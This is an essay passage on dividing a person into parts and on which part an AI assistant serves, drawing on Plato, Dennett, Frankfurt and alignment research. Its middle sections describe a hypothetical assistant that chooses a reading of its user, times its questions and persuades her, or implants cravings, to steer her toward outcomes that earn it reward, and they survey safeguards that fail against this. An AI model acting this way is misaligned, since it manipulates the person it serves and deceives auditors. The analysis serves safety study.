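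To apply Bernheim's rule about misunderstandings, we could ask Emma at lunch how bad she will feel in the evening, then check whether she was right. If she underestimates the discomfort, we can discard her order without dividing her into selves. If she predicts it correctly and orders the burger anyway, both choices count and we can't say which meal is better for her. Someone who still ignored her order, on the grounds that it came only from her craving, would be dividing her into parts and siding with one of them.

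## An AI that chooses how to divide the person it serves

A friend who sides with one part of Emma usually doesn't benefit from the choice, but an AI assistant might benefit if its training rewards some outcomes more than others. Since any values can fit a person's behavior unless we assume something about her rationality, the assistant could pick whatever division supports the outcome it favors. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that which part of a person's psychology an AI should serve is under-specified. For example, designers haven't settled whether an AI should serve someone's present self or her future one.

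### A hidden part that wants status

Wei Dai's post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a person with two parts. The unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious part controls what the person says and does. It seeks pleasure, avoids pain, and holds whatever ideals the unconscious part has given it. In Dai's example, a number theorist suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and turns to politics and philanthropy. The unconscious part made the change to gain status and power, but the conscious part doesn't know this.

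Dai asks whose preferences we should try to satisfy. If we look at the whole person, the hidden part's goals seem to be the real ones and the ideals only a means to them. But perhaps only the conscious part matters morally. Its ideals keep changing, however, so what we would learn about them depends on when we look. We could also seek a compromise between the two parts, though Dai doesn't see a clear rationale for one.

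Suppose Kate worked on number theory for ten years and said she loved it for its own sake. Last spring, soon after a prize made her famous, she lost interest and announced that she wanted to fight malaria. Her assistant can accept one of three invitations for her: a year at a quiet institute to finish a proof, an unglamorous job analyzing data for a malaria charity, or a role as the public face of a large foundation. The scores in the table are invented.

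| Reading of Kate | Institute | Data job | Public role | Decline all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status:** her hidden part's goals are her real ones | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| **Ideals:** her hidden part tampered with her love of mathematics | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Sincere:** she is one agent who changed her mind | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

Each reading favors a different invitation, yet all three explain the ten years of mathematics, the change after the prize, and Kate's honest denial that she cares about fame. Under the ideals reading, the assistant would also have to explain why Kate's old ideals deserve more protection than her new ones, since in Dai's model the hidden part also gave Kate her love of number theory.

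New evidence could help. If Kate worked for the charity anonymously for years, the status reading would look less likely, but someone who believed it could reply that she expected people to find out eventually.

### Starting from the verdict

Suppose the assistant's training rewards it for finished tasks, and the public role would bring hundreds of them. The assistant could compare the three readings, see that the status reading supports taking the public role, and adopt it. An auditor who checked only whether this reading fits Kate's record would find nothing wrong. But Kate would learn nothing about herself from the recommendation, because the assistant would have adopted another reading if the institute had involved more tasks.

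An assistant that does this repeatedly may contradict itself. It might treat Kate as a status seeker when she chooses a job and as a sincere altruist when she chooses a charity. An auditor could look for such switches, although a person's motives can also differ between decisions.

The assistant could also change how finely it divides Dai or how much weight it gives each part. If it adds up the scores for the three readings, the institute scores highest with 14 points, against 13 for each of the other invitations. But Dai's hidden part wants both status and power. If the assistant splits it into two parts, each with the hidden part's original scores, the public role scores highest, with 22 points to the institute's 17. Splitting comfort into sleep and ease changed the advice to Grace in a similar way.

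This can happen without any strategy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that combining a person's layers of preference into one objective favors whichever signals are easiest to observe or optimize. An assistant can count Kate's invitations and press mentions more easily than it can measure whether she still finds prime numbers beautiful.

### Changing the person to fit the division

An assistant could also influence Kate until her behavior fits the division it favors. Researchers have tested a milder version of this on people judging a computer game.

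In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviors, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their answers. To do this, the algorithm has to assume a model of how people make these comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers can get people to follow the assumed model instead of adjusting the model to people.

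Participants compared short paths of a van driving toward a destination. Each move cost points, coins earned a few, and reaching the destination earned many. The researchers tried to make people's answers fit one of two models:

- **Score so far:** people prefer the path that has earned more points.
- **Decision quality:** people prefer the path that gives up fewer of the points that perfect play would earn.

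If one path includes a coin but leads away from the destination, and the other leads straight toward the destination, the first model favors the path with the coin and the second favors the direct path.

The table shows how often people's answers matched each model, first in a control group and then in a group that the researchers tried to influence toward that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Decision quality |
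|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use the model | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training them, then switching to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people toward the score model, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to move people toward one model significantly moved them toward another.

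People also followed a rule they only partly accepted. After training, each person rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average rating was 4.2 out of 7 among those who had learned to judge paths by the score so far, and 6.3 among those who had learned to judge decision quality.

In these experiments, researchers rather than an AI influenced people, and they did so openly to help algorithms learn more accurately. They taught everyone the game's point values and tried to change only how people used them. The two models also describe how people express preferences, not which parts they have. The results still suggest a risk for Kate. If her assistant asked her every evening which invitation would do most for her reputation, a year of her answers might fit the status reading very well because the questions had influenced her, even if that reading was wrong at the start.

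Conversations with chatbots can also change which values people report. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 adults give advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any values, but the people who chatted with them still put more weight on personal values relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, and the shift had almost disappeared by the next task. An assistant that estimated the weights of Kate's parts right after a chat might therefore overestimate how much she cares about status.

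The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. Among the 26 people it pushed to be stricter, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one. Some of the change could be the drift of extreme ratings toward the average, because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, although Teng and colleagues report analyses that rule this out.

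### Rigging the question

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyze agents that learn what to aim for while they are already acting. After each history *h* of actions and observations, the agent has an average reward function *R̄*(*h*), which weights each candidate by its probability. The learning process is unriggable if

sum of *P*(*h* | π) · *R̄*(*h*) over all complete histories *h*

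is the same for every policy π the agent could follow, and remains so from any point it has reached. Otherwise the agent can steer what it will learn, and the process is riggable.

In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points to a child who aims to be a banker, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 point to a child who aims to be a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother takes away 1 point whatever the goal, the child gets 9 points by asking her and only 1 by asking the father.

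Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent in a small grid where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent avoided them. As long as it didn't ask, it gave each career a 50 percent chance of being right, so it went for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points but earned −0.1 under the correct reward function.

Kate's assistant could choose when to ask her, the way the child chooses which parent to ask. Suppose she would pick the data job if it asked her at her desk and the public role if it asked her after an awards dinner. An assistant that gains more from the public role would wait until after the dinner to ask. If she would pick the data job on both occasions, it might not ask at all.

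Being unriggable isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. A white win is still the goal half the time, so the average doesn't change. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

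Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the world alone determines how likely each reward function is to be right, and the agent only discovers facts about that world. For Kate, there would have to be a fact about which reading is right, and her assistant would have to be unable to change it.

### When influence overrides the person

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose using regret, the reward a person misses out on, to test for manipulation. Under this test, an AI overrides a person's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her behavior leads to high regret by her own reward function.

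Suppose the sincere reading is correct, and the assistant campaigns until Kate takes the public role. She gets 3 instead of 9, so her regret is 6 and the assistant has overridden her. But the assistant could claim that the campaign changed what she wants, and describe her with a reward function that favors the data job before the campaign and the public role afterward. That description fits her behavior equally well and gives a regret of zero. The test therefore works only if the assistant can't choose the reward function used to judge it.

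The test also has no natural zero, because Kate surely makes some mistakes and would have some regret even if the assistant left her alone. By this definition, failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her.

Uncertainty can make overriding attractive. Suppose the assistant is 99 percent sure of Kate's original preferences, and leaving her alone would be worth 9 by those preferences. It could instead give her a new craving that is very easy to satisfy. Her life would then be worth 8.9 by her original preferences, or 30 if the craving counts as one of her real preferences. The expected value is

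0.99 × 8.9 + 0.01 × 30 ≈ 9.11,

so the assistant would create the craving. The assistant gets to design the craving, so it can look for one that satisfies this calculation.

### Safeguards and how they fail

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI that can change what a person wants, and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. The paper analyzes a person's reward functions at different times, but the same problems arise for parts of a person that exist at the same time.

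One safeguard is to fix the division before the assistant knows which options it will have to judge. This prevents it from choosing a division to reach a particular verdict, but may hold the person to preferences they no longer have. If the assistant had settled on Kate's love of mathematics two years ago, it would keep steering her back to the institute, even if she had changed her mind for good reasons. Checking the person's preferences again later may not help. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI that learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist keeps showing him conspiracies, and Bob keeps approving. Serving someone's initial wishes can also make him regret having them. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry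 and keep him there.

The assistant could instead act only when every plausible reading agrees. Carroll and colleagues study a rule that lets an AI influence a person only if every reward function she could have rates the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Declining all the invitations scores 4 on each reading of Kate, while each invitation scores below 4 on two of them, so the assistant would decline everything. Similarly, welfare criteria that require agreement often leave options unranked. The rule also gives the assistant a new way to manipulate the result, because it can block any option by adding a reading that opposes it. To prevent this, someone else would have to decide which readings are plausible.

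Averaging avoids this paralysis, but as we saw, the assistant can change the result by splitting a part. It can also do so by changing the units. If it doubles every score in the sincere reading, the data job beats the institute 22 to 16. Carroll and colleagues consider averaging over the reward functions a person would have had without the AI, which removes some of the incentive to create new ones. But this wouldn't protect Derek, who would still want to be a poet if nobody interfered.

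Asking Kate seems the most respectful approach, but in Dai's model only her conscious part can answer. That part doesn't know about the hidden one, so she would reject the status reading whether or not it was true. Her answer may also depend on how and when the assistant asks, and on what they have just discussed. Waiting a day might remove an accidental shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found, but Teng and colleagues' results suggest that two weeks might not undo deliberate persuasion.

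To remove the incentive for persuasion, Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened without the agent. An agent that must follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write them itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Kate's assistant could likewise use the division she would have chosen if she had never talked to it. That division is hard to work out, especially after they have talked every day for years. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a lot in advance, which brings back the risk of lock-in.

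Combining safeguards could still help. Kate could choose a division with a person she trusts before any invitations arrive, and review it once a year without the assistant. This would make it harder for the assistant to choose a division to suit itself, though it wouldn't show that Kate's division was correct.

### Evidence from deployed systems

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study showing that a deployed AI system chooses how to divide its users in order to reach a conclusion it favors. The closest evidence concerns broader effects on people's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to leave her value judgments to Claude, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's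 view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. Training an AI on such ratings could therefore favor whatever part of a person enjoys the conversation over a part that would regret it later, even if the AI has no model of the person's parts. Sharma and colleagues also note that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer to the AI.

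A more direct test would be to give copies of an assistant the same record of a person but reward each copy for a different outcome. If the copies then divided her into different parts, and each division favored the outcome its copy was rewarded for, that would be evidence that the assistant was choosing its division to increase its own reward.

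## Tests for a correct division, compared across the cases

An auditor who caught an assistant choosing divisions to suit itself would still need to know what counts as a good reason for choosing one. The cases so far offer several kinds of reason, depending on what the data left undetermined.

| Case | What the data left open | What narrowed it | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's Saturdays | Which preferences belong together, number of parts | Two questions on one morning | Richer data |
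| Lotteries | Which preferences belong together | Assuming that each part maximizes expected utility | Restricted preferences |
| The diner | Number of parts, their rankings | Using as few rankings as possible | Convention |
| Emma's bookings | Successive selves, faculties or no parts | Watching what she orders | Richer data |
| Felix's evenings | What he wants, and which part wants it | Assuming which choices are mistakes and what each part cares about | Value judgment, restricted preferences |
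| Grace's drives | How finely to divide comfort | Choosing a list of drives to start from | Value judgment |
| Mice in a maze | Number of drives | Predicting new recordings, then stopping at drives that are easy to name | Richer data, convention |
| Iris's brain | One system or two, and whether they have preferences | Scans, brain stimulation, clearer instructions | Mechanism |
| Jack's dollar | Rankings and weights of the parts | Preferring the least internal conflict | Convention |
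| Kate's invitations | Which motives are really hers | Letting her choose a division in advance | Value judgment |

Whether richer data help depends on how the parts combine. Two answers on the same morning can separate Ana's parts, which take turns, but no number of answers can separate Felix's, which both contribute to every choice. The number of parts is harder to settle. Behavior often sets a minimum, but in most of these cases people chose the actual number because it was simple or easy to interpret.

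### Counting opposed desires

One test is to use as few parts as possible, so that each part explains something the others can't. This test works for the pizza customer, who refuses to trade in either direction and so needs at least two parts. It fails for the moral twin, whose two motives fit a single ranking, and for the guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake and seems to need more parts as the number of slices grows.

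Plato's argument in Book IV of the *Republic* also infers parts from what a single thing couldn't do. Its premise is that a thing without parts can't act in opposite ways toward the same object at once. Socrates gives the example of an archer, who pushes the bow away with one hand and draws it near with the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, this premise allows a person without parts to have opposed attitudes at different times, even in quick alternation, which is how Hobbes explained inner conflict. It also allows her to have opposed attitudes about different things, like a desire for champagne and a desire for a martini. Strotz's successive selves don't count as parts by this argument, because Emma's morning self and lunchtime self are never present together.

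Socrates relies on cases that neither explanation seems to fit. One is the thirsty man who refuses to drink. Another is Leontius, who wants to look at the corpses of executed men and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covers his face for a while, then gives in and runs over to look. Socrates assigns the desire to appetite and the disgust to spirit.

This argument may produce too many parts. Duncombe, in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument*, illustrates the problem with a man called Tantalus, who is cold and wants a hot drink but dislikes sweetness. If the only drink available is hot and sweet, his appetite both desires and rejects it, so by the same reasoning appetite must itself have two parts. Further conflicts could keep splitting those parts indefinitely.

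Interpreters have replied in several ways:

- Some count only a conflict between a desire and an aversion to that desire, as when someone wants to eat meat and is disgusted at wanting it.
- Others require a conflict about what is good or best for the person.
- A modern book on the dialogue, also titled *Plato’s Republic*, requires a desire opposed by a reason. Someone who is both hungry and tired has two desires, but her soul isn't divided. A smoker who wants a cigarette and refuses it because she is trying to quit has at least two parts.
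- Duncombe argues that thirst is a desire for drink, not for hot drink or sweet drink, and that the opposite aversion is also to drink alone. We then can't keep splitting appetite by adding qualities such as heat and sweetness.

The smoker's test would treat Grace's drives for sleep and ease as two desires of one part, even on evenings when they conflict over a film. But anyone who uses this test already assumes that the difference between desires and reasons is what separates one part from another, and opposition alone doesn't establish that.

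Interpreters can also assume the list of parts they are trying to establish. Hendrik Lorenz suggests that reason must be what opposes the thirsty man's desire, because spirit would be indifferent to drinking. A review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2008) objects that this assumes the soul has only three parts and that spirit is the third.

The number of parts also depends on which conflicts we consider. In Book X, a stick looks bent in water to someone who has measured it and knows it is straight. Singpurwalla, in *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, explains that this conflict separates a part that calculates from a part that trusts appearances. She thinks the second part includes both spirit and appetite. Plato also divides appetites more finely in later books, into necessary ones, unnecessary ones that a person can regulate, and lawless ones. A person can then be ruled in five ways: by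 reason, by spirit, or by any of these three kinds of appetite. Even Book IV mentions the three parts "and any others there may be in between".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Plato by pointing out that he relies on more than conflict. Conflict shows that there must be a division somewhere, but not what the parts are like. Socrates works out what they are like from broader patterns, such as the differences between people who live for wisdom, for honor and for money. This makes the argument stronger, but it also makes it depend on how much of human behavior the three parts explain, and a different list of parts might explain as much.

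### Patterns that predict

Testing how well a division explains or predicts behavior can rule out models that are too simple. For the mice in the maze, models with two drives predicted new recordings better than models with one. The test is worse at ruling out extra drives, since a redundant third drive did no harm in Ashwood and colleagues' simulation.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that such models can describe something real. He prints a row of black bars several times, with different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in one picture takes 900 bits. Unless the noise has swamped the bars, writing "ten black, ten white, and so on" and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list. He counts beliefs and desires as real patterns because they let us predict what people will do without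 tracking every detail of their brains.

More than one pattern can be real in this sense. Suppose Jones and another observer each have a compact account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Their accounts mostly agree but sometimes predict different things. Each observer is right in some of these cases, neither can find a way to improve their account, and both treat their own wrong predictions as noise.

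The observers may disagree even about whether Ella will take her own life, with Jones predicting that she won't. If she does, Jones can call his failed prediction noise, just as the other observer did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. A close look at her last moments would favor the other observer, but Dennett replies that this means switching to a more detailed kind of description than either of them was using. He concludes that no deeper fact makes one account the true one, but he doesn't think every account is acceptable. An account fails if its defender needs increasingly strange excuses, such as claiming that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

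This is a stronger claim than we needed for Felix, whose two divisions always lead to the same predictions about what he does. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and his rival can disagree, unlike the two scales.

In another of Dennett's examples, which is closer to Felix's case, two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because each thinks it is running a different program. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. Similarly, Felix's friends could agree with someone else about which evenings he will spend at home but disagree about which of those evenings are mistakes.

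A realist can reply that fitting the behavior isn't enough. Millhouse (2021) proposes asking how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should compute the interpretation. Suppose a short program could turn a record of Ella's brain into Jones's account, but a program for the other account needed a long list of special cases. Jones's account would then have a better claim to be true, even if both predicted her behavior equally well.

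This reply is promising when the programs differ greatly in length, but it is weaker in Felix's case. If a short program could read scores for fitness and comfort from his brain, a few more lines could move points from one score to the other and produce scores for indoor and outdoor parts. The first program would be only slightly shorter, and a different programming language might make it the longer one.

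Golovko (2019), in *D. Dennett and Scientific Realism*, adds the requirement that a real pattern must represent the probable causes of what we observe. This requirement is harder to meet by rewriting a program.

### Mechanisms and interventions

Two divisions that predict the same behavior today may predict different results from a drug, a tax or a new habit, so knowing the causes matters to anyone who wants to help. Research on mechanisms has also produced evidence against some divisions. For example, Lakhani and colleagues' review of 80 brain-imaging studies didn't find the separate impulsive and patient systems that one theory of Iris would need. Even when mechanisms are separate, such as habit and planning, they don't always have separate goals.

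A person may also seem to have sharply defined parts even though nothing in her brain has the same boundaries. Dennett uses a second set of pictures to show how this could happen. He starts with blurry clusters of dots instead of bars. A program then repeatedly picks a small strip of the picture and gives every dot in it the color of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although the program contains no instruction to draw them.

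A careful observer could still tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second are more often a dot out of place. Dennett thinks it can be sensible to ignore the difference and describe both as bars. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspect that language similarly makes our beliefs look more definite than the brain processes behind them. If so, Kate's description of a part of her that loves mathematics may be clear partly because of the words she uses.

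Stability is another test for artifacts, since a part that exists only because of how we asked our questions should disappear when we ask different ones. This test counts against Hugo's drives, which changed with the questionnaire, and in favor of the students' target, obstacle and path modules, which kept roughly the same relative strength when Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions. It doesn't help us choose between Felix's two divisions, which are equally stable because they predict the same behavior in every environment. Instability isn't always a bad sign either, because the strict manager who is a pushover at home has a persona that is supposed to vanish after work.

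Plato describes how strengthening one part of the soul might affect the others. Socrates says that when someone's desires flow strongly toward one thing, they weaken toward others, like a stream diverted into another channel. Brown uses this in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* to explain why reason, spirit and appetite belong to one soul. When a person's love of honor grows, that person's other desires automatically weaken, but other people's desires do not.

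Suppose a helper boosted Grace's ambition and her wish for comfort faded. By Brown's reasoning, that would be evidence that the two belong to the same person. It wouldn't show that they are separate parts, because a single preference shifting from rest toward work would look the same.

### Parts that do better together

Lee and colleagues require that every part do better in the whole than alone. This condition would explain why the whole holds together. It excludes some uninformative divisions, such as splitting Grace into exact copies of herself, but infinitely many other divisions can satisfy it.

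The condition may also exclude parts that exist. If an addiction ruins everything else someone cares about, her other parts don't benefit from coexisting with it, but they are still parts of her. In the *Republic*, even a tyrant at war with himself has reason, spirit and appetite. Brown distinguishes the harmony a virtuous person achieves from a more basic unity that every human soul has.

Basic unity requires some cooperation among a person's parts. Socrates argues that a gang of thieves couldn't carry out a crime if its members were unjust to one another, and Brown applies the same idea to the soul, whose parts must be orderly enough for the person to act at all. This requirement is more plausible than the requirement that every part gain, but almost any division of a functioning person would satisfy it.

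### Asking the person

Grace could also tell us which of her desires she wants to act on. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains why her answer might have special authority. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, while a second-order desire is a desire about desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he has a second-order desire that the wish to refrain be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt says, the desire that moves him is in a sense not his own.

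A helper can have a reason to side with one of a person's desires without first deciding how many parts the person has. When Schelling's traveler asks for a room without a television, he shows that he doesn't want his later wish to watch the movie to determine what he does. A helper can respect that preference whether the later wish belongs to a later self, a faculty or the same undivided man.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the others. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that one seems to need support from a fourth. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire, which leaves no further question at higher levels. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it carefully and has no reason to doubt the answer can stop,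 even though he could always check again.

This may end the regress of desires, but it doesn't tell us whether the whole person made the commitment or only a part of him. In a story of Plato's that Brown discusses, one part of a young man comes to rule the others. After seeing his honor-loving father killed or reduced to poverty, he concludes that it would be safer to pursue money, which is the goal of appetite, and he organizes his life around it. If asked which desires he wants to act on, he would sincerely endorse his desire for money.

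If we dismiss his endorsement on the grounds that appetite has taken over his reason, we are relying on Plato's division to decide whether to believe him, so we can't also use his answer as evidence for that division. Kate's assistant faces the same difficulty if it rejects what she says on the grounds that a hidden part of her wants status.

### When the tests disagree

These tests can favor different divisions of the same person. Felix scores a run at 5, a swim at 4 and television at 3. Suppose that a scan shows that his brain computes fitness and comfort separately, that in winter running loses half its value to him and nothing else changes, and that when asked, he says he is partly a runner, partly a swimmer and partly a homebody.

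| Test | Division it favors | Fair choice after a week of running |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest parts | Felix as one part | Run |
| Best prediction of his choices | No preference | No answer |
| Separate mechanisms | Fitness and comfort | Television |
| Stability from summer to winter | Indoor and outdoor | Swim |
| Every part gains | None with two or more parts | No answer |
| His own view | Runner, swimmer and homebody | Swim or television |

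The stability test favors dividing him into indoor and outdoor parts, because we can explain his winter behavior by halving the outdoor part's weight, without changing what either part prefers. If we divide him into fitness and comfort parts instead, the fitness part has to switch from preferring a run to preferring a swim. No division passes the test of gains, because each part, left alone with the same options, would choose its favorite and couldn't do better by joining the others.

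More evidence about Felix might remove some of the conflict. For example, the scan may have missed a signal for being outdoors. But the tests also measure different things. A division that matches how his brain works may not be the one he recognizes, and neither has to be the simplest.

### Whom a helper should serve

Someone who thinks that exactly one division is correct will conclude that some of these tests are misleading. That view is most plausible if the parts are like agents. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that Plato's appetite can reason about how to get what it wants and has a conception of its own good. He points out that ex-smokers can work out elaborate plans for getting cigarettes and feel drawn to take the first step, while still judging it best not to smoke.

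If Felix has a comfort part like this, a helper who never lets him rest neglects something with its own interests. It makes sense to be fair to that part, but the helper would still have to decide how much it counts. Plato thinks reason should rule because it can know what is good for each part and for the whole. We could accept his three parts without accepting this argument for reason's authority.

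A helper who believes the parts are real doesn't have to treat each one as a separate client, either. Brown argues that the soul's parts are distinct sources of action but that the whole soul is responsible for what a person does. Holding reason alone responsible for an act of appetite would mean blaming a part that didn't produce the act. A helper could likewise believe that Felix has several parts and still aim at what is good for Felix.

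On a second view, several divisions are correct, each for a different purpose. This is close to Dennett's position, which leaves the choice between equally good patterns to the observer's practical needs. A coach might divide Felix into fitness and comfort, while an architect designing his house might find indoor and outdoor parts more useful. The helper should then use the division that suits the task. But if the helper also chooses the task, it can favor one outcome, like the assistant that picks whichever reading of Kate favors the public role. Kate should therefore choose the purpose herself, before she or the assistant knows which invitation it supports. If two divisions still serve her purpose equally well and recommend different things, there is no further fact about which part the helper has wronged.

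On a third view, parts are only a way of describing one person. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, leans toward reading Plato this way. He argues that if reason, spirit and appetite each had their own thoughts and feelings, a person's mental life would resemble that of conjoined triplets, but the parts share perceptions and are aware of one another's desires. He asks what we gain by supposing there are several subjects if everything happens as it would with one. Talk of parts can still be informative on this reading. For example, classing someone's thirst as an appetite explains why it keeps coming back, because appetites in general do.

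A helper who takes this view serves only Felix. After Felix has spent a week running, the helper doesn't owe his comfort part an evening of television, though Felix himself might enjoy the change. The helper can also stop asking which division is fair. But people still have conflicts, however we describe them. At lunch, Emma may want the burger but judge that the salad would be better for her, and a friend who wants to serve Emma as a whole has to decide whether to act on her desire or her judgment.
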